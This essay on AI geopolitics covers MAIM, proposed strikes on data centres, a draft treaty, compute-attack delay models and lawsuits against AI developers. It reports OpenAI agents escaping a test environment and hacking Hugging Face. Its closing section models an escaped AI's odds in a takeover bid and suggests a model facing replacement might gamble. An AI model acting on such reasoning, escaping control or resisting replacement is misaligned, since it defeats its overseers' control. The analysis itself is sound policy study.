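If one country is going to get powerful AI first regardless of what treaties limit, it could still try to convince its rivals that it will not use AI to destroy them. Patell and Guest study how the United States might do this, so that a frightened rival does not start a war while it still can. They argue that governments should consider this approach, but do not claim that it is the best way to avoid such a war.

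A rival has reason to attack only if it thinks that AI can give a decisive advantage, that the United States is likely to get one, and that the United States would use it to threaten the rival's survival. If a rival put each of these at 50 per cent, given the ones before it, it would put the chance of all three at 12.5 per cent. If American reassurance halved only the last estimate, the overall chance would fall to about 6 per cent. So reassurance does not have to be perfect if the rival is uncertain about the other two conditions. Patell and Guest doubt that their measures would be enough if the rival is sure that the United States will get a decisive advantage and wants to use it.

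They discuss costly signals and what they call foreclosure guarantees. To send a costly signal, a state either accepts a burden that an aggressive state would find too great, or ensures that it will suffer if it later breaks its word. A public promise is the standard example, because a leader who breaks it may lose the trust of voters and allies. With a foreclosure guarantee, the United States would make it very difficult or impossible for itself to attack a rival's survival. Other measures include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave.

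An aggressive government could promise restraint, wait until it had a decisive advantage, and then break its word. The promise is credible only if the government would lose more than it gained by breaking it, and the gain might be enormous. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit. Foreign governments normally punish broken promises in later dealings, but that may not worry a country that no longer needs them. Intentions can also change, either because a new president takes office or because the same people become more ambitious as they gain power.

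The ABM Treaty shows that restraint can be credible for a long time and still end. Neither side could build a nationwide missile defence quickly or in secret, so the treaty reassured both for decades. In December 2001, when Russia was far weaker than the Soviet Union had been, President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice of US withdrawal, which took effect the following June.

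## Proposals to sabotage or strike a rival's AI projects

A government that doubts its rival's promises could instead try to keep the rival from getting a decisive strategic advantage. Since 2025, several writers have proposed that governments prepare to sabotage or even bomb an AI project that gets too far ahead. Some hope the threat alone will deter the rival. Others treat an attack as a contingency to rehearse, or as the last step in enforcing a treaty.

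### The argument for MAIM

The best-known proposal is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang set out in March 2025. The name imitates mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return.

1. A state that alone had superintelligence could dominate all the others, and if it lost control of the system the result could be even worse. Its rivals' survival is at risk either way.
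2. Governments will understand this while they can still act.
3. An AI project is easier to damage than to protect, because it depends on large, expensive data centres that take a long time to replace.
4. Rivals have ways of attacking that they would actually be willing to use. They could start with covert sabotage, go on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only if those failed.

If all four hold, rivals will sabotage any project that looks like a bid for dominance, and a state that expects this has little reason to make the bid. Hendrycks and his co-authors think MAIM "already describes the strategic picture" facing the AI superpowers. They also want governments to stabilise the standoff by building their capacity for sabotage, telling rivals in advance how they would escalate, and keeping data centres away from cities.

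Much of this is a forecast about what great powers will fear and do. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* presents it that way before breaking it into separate claims. The forecast could fail because leaders don't take superintelligence seriously enough to fear it, or because they fear it but decide that attacking a nuclear power is worse.

MAIM aims at much less than rollback. If the threat works, neither side attacks, and the rival keeps its government, its army and most of its AI industry. Strategists call this kind of threat deterrence by denial, which means convincing an opponent that an action would fail. Under MAD, which was deterrence by punishment, a nuclear attack might well have destroyed its targets, but the attacker would have lost its own cities. A threat of denial is weak if the threatened attack would have little effect, so MAIM depends heavily on how much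 sabotage can delay a rival's project.

### The CNAS report

The 2026 CNAS report on AGI is closer to a contingency plan. In it, Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration, assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and asks what Washington and Beijing would do.

Stokes considers force mainly as a response to the United States falling behind. He thinks China could make a "surprise technological breakthrough" and reach AGI first, or come close. In that case, he argues, Washington should consider diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks and military strikes on the data centres that train and run the Chinese system, including preventive strikes before the system is finished.

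*Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the official as writing that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". He is much more worried about bombing, which would cross a threshold that the two countries have never crossed. A French article, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, reports that he calls strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

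Wilkins's headline makes the report sound more aggressive than its formal recommendations are. CNAS recommends rehearsing an intervention in a scenario exercise and finding better ways to track how close a project is to AGI. At an online event in early September, Stokes said the Pentagon and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such an intervention. Such an exercise is inexpensive, and it might well convince officials that their options are worse than they had assumed.

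The report also recommends preparing to steal or reverse-engineer Chinese AGI. This would not stop China's project or deny China the technology, but it is far less likely to start a war. Stokes concedes that it has been decades since American intelligence agencies were organised to steal technological secrets.

His own doubts about whether AGI would bring dominance weaken the case for strikes, because a government that shares them should be less willing to risk a war over who gets AGI first. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, said that striking data centres over how China might use them in future would be "the height of recklessness".

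### A treaty with force behind it

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would allow force only to back up a treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt superintelligence development until it can be done safely, which they think could take decades.

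The draft treaty has the United States and China lead a coalition that would try to include every country. It bans training runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. Many existing models took more computation to train than the ban would allow, including DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about four times the limit.

The treaty also bans any concentration of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s outside monitored facilities. At 40 per cent of their maximum speed, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach the monitored threshold and nearly five years to reach the banned one. A cheater who stayed within the chip limit could do small runs in secret, but a large one would be impractical. Better algorithms would gradually make even small runs more dangerous, so the draft also restricts some AI research.

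The ordinary penalties are sanctions, visa bans and similar pressure. Article XII also allows "Protective Actions", which can include sabotage and military force, against a state or group that is trying to build superintelligence. These are a last resort, except in emergencies. The article applies even to countries that never joined the treaty. It prohibits using an attack as a pretext for regime change or taking territory, and requires the attacker to explain publicly what it is doing and what would make it stop. Other members promise not to retaliate.

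The draft explicitly separates a disarming strike from rollback, and it tries to solve the problem the United States had in Korea in 1950, when the limits on MacArthur were secret. A public statement of aims is an improvement, though a frightened government may not believe it.

The treaty would help most against a third country, because a country that built superintelligence against the wishes of both the United States and China would have few protectors. Kennedy hoped for a similar joint front with Khrushchev against China's nuclear programme, but did not get one.

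The agreement would help much less if the violator were the United States or China. Either could block decisions from inside the coalition, and either could answer an attack with nuclear weapons. A government that had already broken the treaty could not be relied on to keep a promise not to retaliate. The paper acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement does not exist yet.

### No clear line

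The Soviet Union could tell which actions would trigger American nuclear retaliation. Identifying which AI project is a bid for dominance is much harder, because AI companies train new models all the time and a model that looks ordinary during training may turn out to be very capable. Stokes warns that AGI might arrive without a distinct moment that outsiders could observe.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered critics of MAIM in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They draw the line at the stage where AI systems take over AI research and start improving their successors without much human help. This is a sensible place for it because a small lead could then quickly become a large one. Defenders can also argue that nuclear deterrence worked even though some of its lines were vague, since nobody knew exactly what would have started a war over Berlin.

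In 2026, however, the proposed line looked blurry. If Amodei is right that AI is already helping to build its successors, American companies may have partly crossed the line, gradually and with people still steering much of the work. No government is publicly known to have responded with serious sabotage. That is some evidence against the claim that MAIM already describes how states behave, although Chinese leaders may not yet have believed that the danger was close.

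The draft treaty replaces this judgement with a limit of 10^24 operations. The limit is a poor measure of danger, since it would cover many harmless models, but both sides would know whether they had crossed it, and clarity probably matters more than accuracy in a threat. The limit only works as a shared line if the rival has accepted it or at least knows that the other side will enforce it.

### What an attacker could know

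Even if the line were clear, a government would have to find out whether its rival had crossed it, and satellite images of data centres would not be enough. American intelligence misjudged the nuclear programmes of China and Iraq, which should have been easier to recognise.

Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are relatively easy to spy on because they employ thousands of people, who carry phones and talk to colleagues at other companies, and because their most important facilities are enormous. This seems right about current companies, but it would be less true of a state project run by a small, isolated staff.

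Even good intelligence agencies could raise mostly false alarms if real bids for dominance are rare. Suppose a rival makes a bid in 5 per cent of years. Agencies detect 80 per cent of real bids, and wrongly report one in 10 per cent of the years without a bid. Over a thousand years they would raise 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones. An alarm would therefore be right only about 30 per cent of the time, and most governments would want better odds before bombing a rival's AI projects.

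Covert sabotage requires less certainty than a military strike because a mistake does less harm, which is an advantage of starting with mild measures. But states might therefore sabotage each other's projects quite often on weak evidence, and the victims would have trouble telling a limited operation from the start of a larger attack.

### How much delay an attack could cause

A quantitative model published in 2026 uses four steps to estimate how far attacks on compute would set back the United States or China.

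1. The author picks a target, the amount of "effective compute" needed to build AI at the level the attacker fears. Effective compute combines the number of operations with the efficiency of the algorithms, so a method that halves the operations needed counts as a doubling.
2. A forecast gives the growth of the world's compute and each country's share. The author estimates China's share at about 14 per cent and assumes that tighter restrictions reduce it to 9 per cent by the time of the attack.
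3. A second forecast, of software progress, gives the rate at which researchers with a given amount of compute improve their algorithms.
4. The author removes some of the compute, runs the forecast again, and measures how much later the country reaches the target.

The scenarios differ in how much compute the attacker destroys, whether it also cuts the supply of new chips, and whether it attacks once or keeps going. The author assumes that the defender continues to build data centres as fast as planned and pays whatever this costs.

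A single attack on a country's existing compute has little lasting effect, even if it destroys 90 per cent, because the loss stays the same size while the total keeps growing. Suppose the country's compute would otherwise triple every year. A year after the attack, it would have 2.1 times its pre-attack amount instead of three times, or 70 per cent of what it had planned. After two years it would have 90 per cent.

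Cutting the supply of new chips raises the maximum delay nearly tenfold, but mostly if it is done early. By the time there is good evidence of dangerous systems, the defender has already installed most of the chips it needs. Doing both makes the effect last longer but doesn't add much to the maximum. The longest delays require the attacker to keep destroying nearly all new compute indefinitely, which amounts to a permanent war.

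When the attack comes in the last year before superintelligence, the delay is at most three years in any scenario. Across all the scenarios, the author suggests assuming a delay of very roughly one to five years.

The defender can further reduce the effect of an attack by pooling its compute. In the model, the government gives 90 per cent of the surviving compute to its leading company, which stops serving customers and uses all its compute for research. Pooling nearly cancels the effect of the combined attack on existing compute and chip supply. Some of the smaller attacks backfire, because the leading company ends up with more compute than it would have had without the attack.

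For example, suppose the leading company has a quarter of the country's compute and uses 63 per cent of that for research, or about 16 per cent of the national total. An attack then destroys 80 per cent of the country's compute. If nine tenths of what survives goes to the company's research, it has 18 per cent of the original total, slightly more than before. If the attack destroyed 90 per cent, the company would have only 9 per cent, clearly less than before. In both cases the country as a whole loses a great deal, including the research of every other company.

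The reliability of the results depends mostly on two assumptions. The first is that the defender keeps building. Private investors would probably hesitate to fund data centres just after a bombing, and a government might not replace all of their money, so the model could understate the delay. The second is that the defender loses only compute, which leaves out the effect of losing staff or electricity.

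The model also assumes that better algorithms can make up for lost compute, especially once AI does much of the research. Kaplan's account of progress at Anthropic supports this to some extent. But researchers need compute to find better algorithms, and if they need more of it than the model assumes, an attack would again cause a longer delay. The three-year figure is therefore more reliable as evidence that bombing cannot stop a determined state for good than as an estimate of how long the state would need.

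The model also suggests that the country with the most reason to attack is poorly placed to do it. The country that is behind has the most reason, and in 2026 that is China. But the author considers a Chinese attack on American compute almost infeasible, because China would have to hit far more sites than the United States would, with armed forces that are less able to operate overseas. China would also damage its own supply of chips. The United States has more military reach but less reason to use it while it leads. It would have both the motive and the means mainly if China made a surprise breakthrough of the kind Stokes imagines.

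### Hiding and hurrying

A threat to attack a rival's project also changes how the rival runs it, as happened with nuclear work in Iraq and Iran. A government that expects attacks on its data centres could spread them out, protect them or put them under military control.

Supporters of MAIM can reply that a rival would slow its own work by hiding it. A large data centre is hard to conceal because of its power supply, and scattering the chips slows training because they have to exchange huge amounts of data. The threat of an attack would therefore slow the rival down even if nobody carried it out. This argument is fair for the largest training runs but weaker for the many smaller experiments that lead to better algorithms, which do not need one giant site.

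Secrecy also makes it harder to verify an agreement to limit AI. Verification depends on counting chips and letting inspectors visit, and both get harder once a government has moved its best projects into protected bases. Outside evaluators would probably lose access too. The paper on the compute model raises a similar objection about the time gained by an attack. The defender would spend that time rebuilding in military facilities and looking for ways to prevent another attack, which would be bad conditions for careful safety research.

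The incentive to hurry is harder to measure. If a state expects a rival to attack its project at a certain stage, it has reason to pass through that stage quickly, perhaps by skipping safety tests. It might instead slow down, as Hendrycks and his co-authors hope. Which it does probably depends on whether it thinks it can finish before the rival notices, so it has good reason to be cautious if it expects to need several more years and to gamble if it thinks it is a few months away.

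### Retaliation by a nuclear power

None of the countries that Israel or the United States has bombed to stop a nuclear programme had nuclear weapons at the time. The United States and China both have them. The US government considered attacking China's programme before China's first nuclear test in October 1964 and largely dropped the idea afterwards.

Data centres have already become military targets. In March 2026, three days after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The Intercept (2026) calls this the first deliberate attack on private-sector data centres in military history. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut off power to some equipment, confirming that such sites are vulnerable to fairly cheap weapons. The strikes are poor evidence about retaliation, because Iran was already at war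 and had little to lose by provoking anyone.

The compute model implies that a campaign big enough to delay an AI project by years would involve attacks on several dozen sites, many of them on the rival's mainland. A government under that kind of attack could not be sure that its nuclear forces would not be next. The usual reply to worries about escalation is that nuclear powers can attack each other without starting a nuclear war. China and the Soviet Union did so on their border in 1969, and India and Pakistan did so in Kashmir in 1999, but in both cases the governments kept the fighting small.

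Cyber sabotage is less provocative than a military strike. Stuxnet did not start a war, but it probably did not delay Iran's nuclear program for long either. The same trade-off probably applies to AI. An attack mild enough to be safe may do too little to deter a rival, and one that would cause a long delay is hard to threaten credibly because carrying it out could be disastrous for the attacker.

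Mild measures such as repeated sabotage, sanctions and the theft of important results might together make a bid for dominance slow and unattractive without any bombing. The modeler thinks cyberattacks or sanctions could deter a state if they were threatening enough, but says nobody knows how well they would work.

### Deterrence or preventive war

Mazarr calls such proposals threats of preventive war, while Hendrycks and his co-authors would call them deterrence. Both descriptions are defensible. The threat is deterrence as long as it makes the rival hold back. If the rival goes ahead and the other state attacks, the attack is preventive, because the rival has not attacked anyone and may never do so.

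MAD had less of this problem because it required each superpower only to refrain from using its nuclear weapons. MAIM requires a state to stop building something that its companies want to build, that is useful for many other purposes, and that the rival is building too. Thomas Schelling, an economist who did much to shape nuclear strategy, called threats meant to make an opponent do something "compellence" and thought compellence was generally harder than deterrence. MAIM is partly compellence, at least for a country whose project is already under way.

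Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a game-theory paper for RAND, finds a less comfortable outcome than either side of this argument wants. If two states play the game only once, both choose sabotage. Some invented payoffs show the logic:

| | B holds back | B sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A sabotages** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

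The first number in each cell is A's payoff. Whatever B does, A gets one more point by sabotaging, and the same is true for B. If both therefore sabotage, they get one point each instead of the three each they would get if neither did.

Repeating the game can make restraint worthwhile. Suppose each state holds back until the other attacks and then sabotages forever. With these payoffs, holding back is worthwhile if there is at least a one-in-three chance after each round that the game continues. States that expect the race to end soon with a permanent winner have less reason to hold back, because they expect few further rounds. Root gets cooperation by adding to the game dangers that build up for both sides, such as misuse and loss of control. States that take those dangers seriously have more reason to agree on limits, because they have more to lose from an unrestrained contest.

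In *Against Racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that international cooperation is better for every major country than a race, and that carefully designed deterrence might help sustain that cooperation. They also doubt that the winner of a race could completely dominate the losers. If they are right about that, the first premise of MAIM is weaker and countries have less reason to attack, which would make MAIM both less credible and less necessary.

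### How likely an attack is

In the RAND paper *Evaluating the Risk of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* (2025), Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash examine what leaders would have to believe before they used force. The decision depends mainly on three variables: how much harm leaders expect if the rival wins, how well they think an attack would work, and how serious they expect its downsides to be. They consider a preventive attack unlikely in most circumstances, but not so unlikely that governments can ignore it.

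The compute model's results fit this judgement. Leaders would be most frightened when a rival was visibly close to superintelligence, but an attack would gain the least time then. Attacking several years earlier might gain more, but few leaders would start a war over a system that did not exist yet. An attack would look attractive only to leaders who were convinced of the danger early, or who were desperate enough later to accept a short delay.

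*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants advised a simulated national security adviser about an imaginary AI emergency. In a scenario called Two Moonshots, players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive American response. This is weak evidence about what a president would do, because players in an exercise do not have to live with a war. It is better evidence that officials looking at the same facts could disagree sharply, depending on what they already believed about reaching AGI first.

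### Riding it out

In a RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States prepare for a rival's progress in AI instead of trying to stop it, slow the race or win it. In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it and still being able to respond. Their strategy has two main parts: making the US AI industry and the systems around it harder to disrupt, and developing ways to counter the new military capabilities that AI gives US adversaries.

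After Anthropic's Mythos found serious flaws in widely used software, a country that repaired its own systems quickly had less to fear from a rival with a similar model. It could do this without knowing how far along the rival was, deciding which training run had gone too far, or getting anyone's consent. Most of the work would be useful even if AGI took much longer than expected or never gave anyone a large advantage.

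The strategy makes sense if AI shifts power gradually. It is much weaker if superintelligence brings a decisive strategic advantage, since by definition other states could not then hold out. It also does little to stop a rival from losing control of its own system, although better defences would limit the damage an escaped system could do abroad.

Some kinds of resilience could also frighten a rival, as missile defences did before the ABM Treaty. Fixing software and keeping spare power supplies should not worry Beijing much, but defences that stopped Chinese missiles would, and China might respond by building more missiles or by attacking while it still could.

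## When the target is a company or an AI system instead of a state

Plans to sabotage or bomb a rival's AI project assume that the attacker has no legal power over it. A government has that power over companies in its own territory, so it rarely needs force to restrain them. An AI system that has escaped everyone's control is a harder case, because neither law nor diplomacy was designed for it.

### What a government can do to its own companies

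A government that considers a domestic developer dangerous can start with a mild measure and move to a harsher one if the company does not change.

| Measure | Who usually decides | What the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Audits and disclosure rules | Legislature or regulator | Its whole business, though outsiders see more of it |
| Licensing | Regulator | Whatever it has permission to build |
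| Exclusion from government contracts | The agency that buys | Its models and its other customers |
| Fines | Court or regulator | Its business, minus the money |
| Injunction (an order to do or stop something) | Court | Everything the order does not forbid |
| Seizure | Executive, with authority from the legislature | Usually a claim to compensation |
| Dissolution | Court | Nothing, though its people and property go elsewhere |

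The milder measures are common. California, for example, has required large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents since January 2026. Dissolution is also legally possible, though US states very rarely do it to a large company. Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, lets its attorney general ask a court to revoke a company's charter for abusing its powers.

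American presidents had to choose between overthrow, containment and bargaining because no judge could make Moscow obey. A company has no army and no protector against its home government, which can demand its documents, fine it for refusing, and send police if it ignores a court order. If the government makes a mistake, the company can appeal and a judge can lift the order, an option Jacobo Arbenz did not have when the CIA helped overthrow him as Guatemala's president in 1954.

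Governments may lack the will to act. They buy the companies' products, they worry that a foreign rival will take the lead, and the companies lobby them. These are real obstacles, but ordinary political ones, and overcoming them doesn't risk a war.

### Truman and the steel mills

The best Cold War test of a forcible takeover at home came during the Korean War. On April 8, 1952, a few hours before steelworkers planned to strike, President Truman ordered his secretary of commerce, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills. He believed a stoppage would immediately endanger national security because nearly all weapons needed steel. The companies' presidents stayed on and ran the mills under government instructions.

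The Supreme Court struck down the seizure on June 2, by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black's opinion, reprinted in FindLaw's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, held that the president needed authority from either Congress or the Constitution and had neither. Two existing laws allowed the government to take property under certain conditions. The government admitted that it had not met those conditions, and called the procedure in one law "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". In 1947, Congress had considered and voted down a proposal to allow seizures in labour emergencies. Black also rejected the argument that the president could, as commander in chief, take private property to keep factories running.

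The *Youngstown* decision limits presidents much more than it limits the government as a whole, because Justice Black wrote that Congress could authorise a seizure like Truman's. The limit on presidents is also less firm than his opinion suggests. According to an encyclopedia entry, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer 343 U.S. 579 (1952)*, only Black and William Douglas insisted on specific legal authority for a seizure, and the three dissenters thought the emergency justified Truman's action. A president facing an AI emergency might persuade some judges who would have ruled against Truman.

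Truman kept the steel mills for nearly eight weeks because an appeals court had suspended the first ruling against him. The workers then struck for 53 days, which caused shortages but not the national catastrophe the government had predicted.

An eight-week government seizure would matter more for an AI developer than it did for the steel mills Truman seized. Truman wanted the mills to keep working, and he could hand them back in much the same state. A government that held an AI developer for that long could copy or delete its models, and a later court ruling could not fully undo either. Seizure also differs from dismantling because it moves a dangerous capability from a company to the state, which is an improvement only if the state will handle it more safely.

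### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon used a much milder measure against Anthropic in 2026. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) recounts that the Pentagon wanted to use the company's Claude models for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which stopped defence contractors from using Claude on Pentagon work. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) notes that no American company had received this designation before.

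The Pentagon had acted under two different statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. In August a federal judge in California barred the administration from enforcing its measures and found that it had unconstitutionally punished the company for protected speech, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. Both rulings can stand because the designations are "distinct agency actions", according to a government filing quoted in MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

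The majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) relies heavily on the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude. These had stopped the model more than once from doing what government users asked, and Anthropic and the Pentagon had recently argued over whether their contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad. The judges thought this gave the Pentagon good reason to doubt that Claude would work when needed. They also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulating AI.

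The statute requires the government to determine that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". Anthropic's lawyer argued that the Pentagon could simply have stopped buying Claude, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). This is a strong objection for the Pentagon's own purchases, but it does not address contractors who use Claude in their Pentagon work. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the judges for using a dictionary to interpret key words of the statute when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on October 13. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three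 major cases since 2018.

Truman's lawyers also argued from wartime need, and they lost. In April 2026, the Washington judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in military purchasing during a war, and refused to suspend the designation, MeriTalk reported. The two cases differ mainly in that Congress had passed a law the Pentagon could rely on, and that refusing to buy a product is a much smaller step than taking a factory.

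Anthropic lost customers because of the designation but continued its research, and by December 2026 it had the highest-ranked public model. The measure therefore resembles a narrow embargo and provides little evidence about whether a government could close a leading developer. The Pentagon objected that Anthropic restricted its models too much, which shows the danger of giving officials the power to close developers. They could use a law written for reckless developers against a cautious one.

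### Lawsuits and a voluntary accord

California's case against OpenAI is a better test of what courts can do about unsafe development. In July 2026, OpenAI agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's computers. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on November 16 and wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up the profits from them (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). His main theory is that OpenAI is a public nuisance, a legal category that states have long used against polluters.

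The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without adequate monitoring, and that it has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges that the company answered subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. The complaint does not seek OpenAI's dissolution. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that California had singled the company out over a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports on the incident.

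If the allegation about the subpoenas is right, legal authority does not guarantee good information. Bonta is still in a far better position than American officials were in 1964, when they could only guess what China was doing at Lanzhou. He can ask a judge to order OpenAI to hand over the records, and the judge can punish the company if it refuses.

Other plaintiffs have sought narrower or broader remedies. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June over ChatGPT's dangers to users, including children. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* calls this the first such suit by a state. On November 12, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, and asked a San Francisco court to block further development of the most advanced models.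 They rely on California's law against unfair business practices and on the company leaders' own warnings that AI endangers humanity, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

The nonprofits' suit comes closest to a legal form of rollback, and it is probably the least likely to succeed. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under that law, unlike the attorney general, have had to show that they lost money or property, which is difficult when the main harm lies in the future. Judges may also hesitate to stop a whole industry when legislators have chosen not to. A victory would bind five American companies and leave their Chinese competitors free to continue.

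The White House chose to bargain with AI companies, and on September 29 President Trump signed an accord of voluntary commitments with them. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start work before they know exactly what to check.

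A voluntary accord is a kind of détente between a government and companies that it could regulate instead. It can be reached quickly because Congress does not have to pass anything. But a company that breaks a voluntary promise has not broken the law, so the accord will probably restrain the companies only as far as they already wanted restraint or fear that something stricter would follow.

### What is left after a company closes

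Even if a court dissolved a leading developer, its employees would still know how to build advanced models, and many would soon do so elsewhere. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft. A court could bar a few named people from the work for a time, but California, where most leading laboratories are, does not generally enforce contracts that stop people from joining a competitor.

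Published methods are even harder to remove. Researchers everywhere have read the papers, and people who move between companies bring along the unpublished tricks.

Employees, thieves or foreign spies could have copied the weights of the company's trained models before the court acted. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. The weights are also valuable property, so a bankruptcy court would normally try to sell them to repay creditors. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, a court approved the sale of its data on about 15 million customers for $305 million.

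A court or regulator could order the company to delete its weights. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, which ran a photo app, delete models it had trained on customers' photos. Such an order works well if the company obeys it, but nobody can prove that no other copy exists.

The chips would also go to new users, because developers rent much of their computing power and the owners of the data centres would look for other tenants. If five developers each had a fifth of the industry's staff and chips, and one was shut down but three quarters of its share went to the other four, the industry would lose only 5 per cent of its staff and chips.

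Closing one company makes most sense when the danger comes from how that company behaves, for instance if it ignores warnings that its competitors would act on. Its staff would then at least work under better management, and the reorganisation would delay their work by some months. If the danger comes from the technology itself, a rule for all developers does much more than closing one of them.

Dissolution is also hard to reverse if it turns out to be a mistake. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had about 85,000 employees when a jury convicted it in 2002 of obstructing an investigation into its client Enron. The firm gave up auditing public companies that summer, and many of its people joined competitors. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then almost nothing was left of the firm.

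### Companies in other countries

A government loses most of these legal powers at its border. It can ask the host country for help, and friendly hosts often give it. In January 2012 New Zealand police raided the home of Kim Dotcom, the founder of the file-sharing site Megaupload, at the request of the United States. He was still fighting extradition more than 12 years later, so even a cooperative host may be slow.

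If the host refuses, any attack on the company takes place on the host's territory and endangers people the host has a duty to protect. The UN Charter prohibits force against a state's territory, including privately owned buildings, except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. The host would probably have to respond in some way even if it disliked the company, because doing nothing would suggest that foreigners could bomb its territory at will.

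*Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a Los Alamos National Laboratory paper, lists as open questions how escalatory an attack on AI infrastructure would be and whether AI companies and scientists would be lawful targets if an enemy used their systems in a war. The usual legal test for a building or other object is whether it makes an effective contribution to military action. A data centre that serves both hospitals and an air force could meet that test, but an attacker would still have to weigh the harm to the hospitals. In peacetime, the question of lawful targets barely arises, because the attack itself would normally be illegal.

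Economic pressure can nearly destroy a foreign company without force. In April 2018 the United States banned American firms from selling parts to the Chinese telecoms company ZTE, which had violated sanctions on Iran and North Korea. Within a month ZTE announced that it had stopped its main operations. Xi Jinping then raised the matter with Trump, who told his officials to find a way to keep the company in business. ZTE paid a $1 billion fine, replaced its board and accepted American-chosen compliance monitors.

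ZTE's case supports both sides of the argument about restriction. The ban worked faster than almost any sabotage could have, and the settlement changed how the company was run. But China moved to protect ZTE as soon as the company's survival was at risk, and it would presumably try harder to save a leading AI laboratory than a maker of phones and network equipment. The ban worked because ZTE could not quickly replace its American parts, and China has since spent heavily to make sure its companies can.

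A developer's project may extend beyond its home country. If a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia, for example, part of its project is on Malaysian soil, and bombing that part would be an attack on Malaysia.

### Whether an AI system can be deterred

Deterrence works on an opponent that notices a threat, weighs the consequences and changes its behaviour. Generous and his co-authors doubt that a powerful AI outside human control would respond this way. They argue that economic sanctions, legal liability and even physical force might lose their effect once such an AI could copy itself and secure its own computing power and energy. They recommend monitoring for such systems and preparing dedicated response teams.

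Gruetzemacher is more hopeful, arguing that a system would find a takeover harder to plan if people had made their infrastructure robust and had credible ways to shut things down in an emergency. The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Generous and colleagues mostly write about deterrence by punishment, which works only if the system has something it cares about losing. Gruetzemacher describes deterrence by denial, for which it is enough that the system prefers not to try something likely to fail.

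Denial alone may not deter a system, though. Imagine a system that values full control at 100, failure at 0 and its present situation at 5. An attempt to take control would be worthwhile at any chance of success above 5 per cent, so defences that cut its chances from 20 per cent to 10 would not deter it. If it valued its present situation at 30, even a 20 per cent chance would be too low. Gruetzemacher notes that a system might take large risks if it knew its developer would soon replace it, since it would have little to lose.

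No one knows whether real AI systems weigh outcomes this consistently, and a system that misjudged its chances could attack against its own interests. The people who build AI are easier to deter because they have money, reputations and permits to lose. The California suit could affect how the next developer tests its systems, regardless of how that developer's AI agents interpret the suit.

### Bargaining with an AI system

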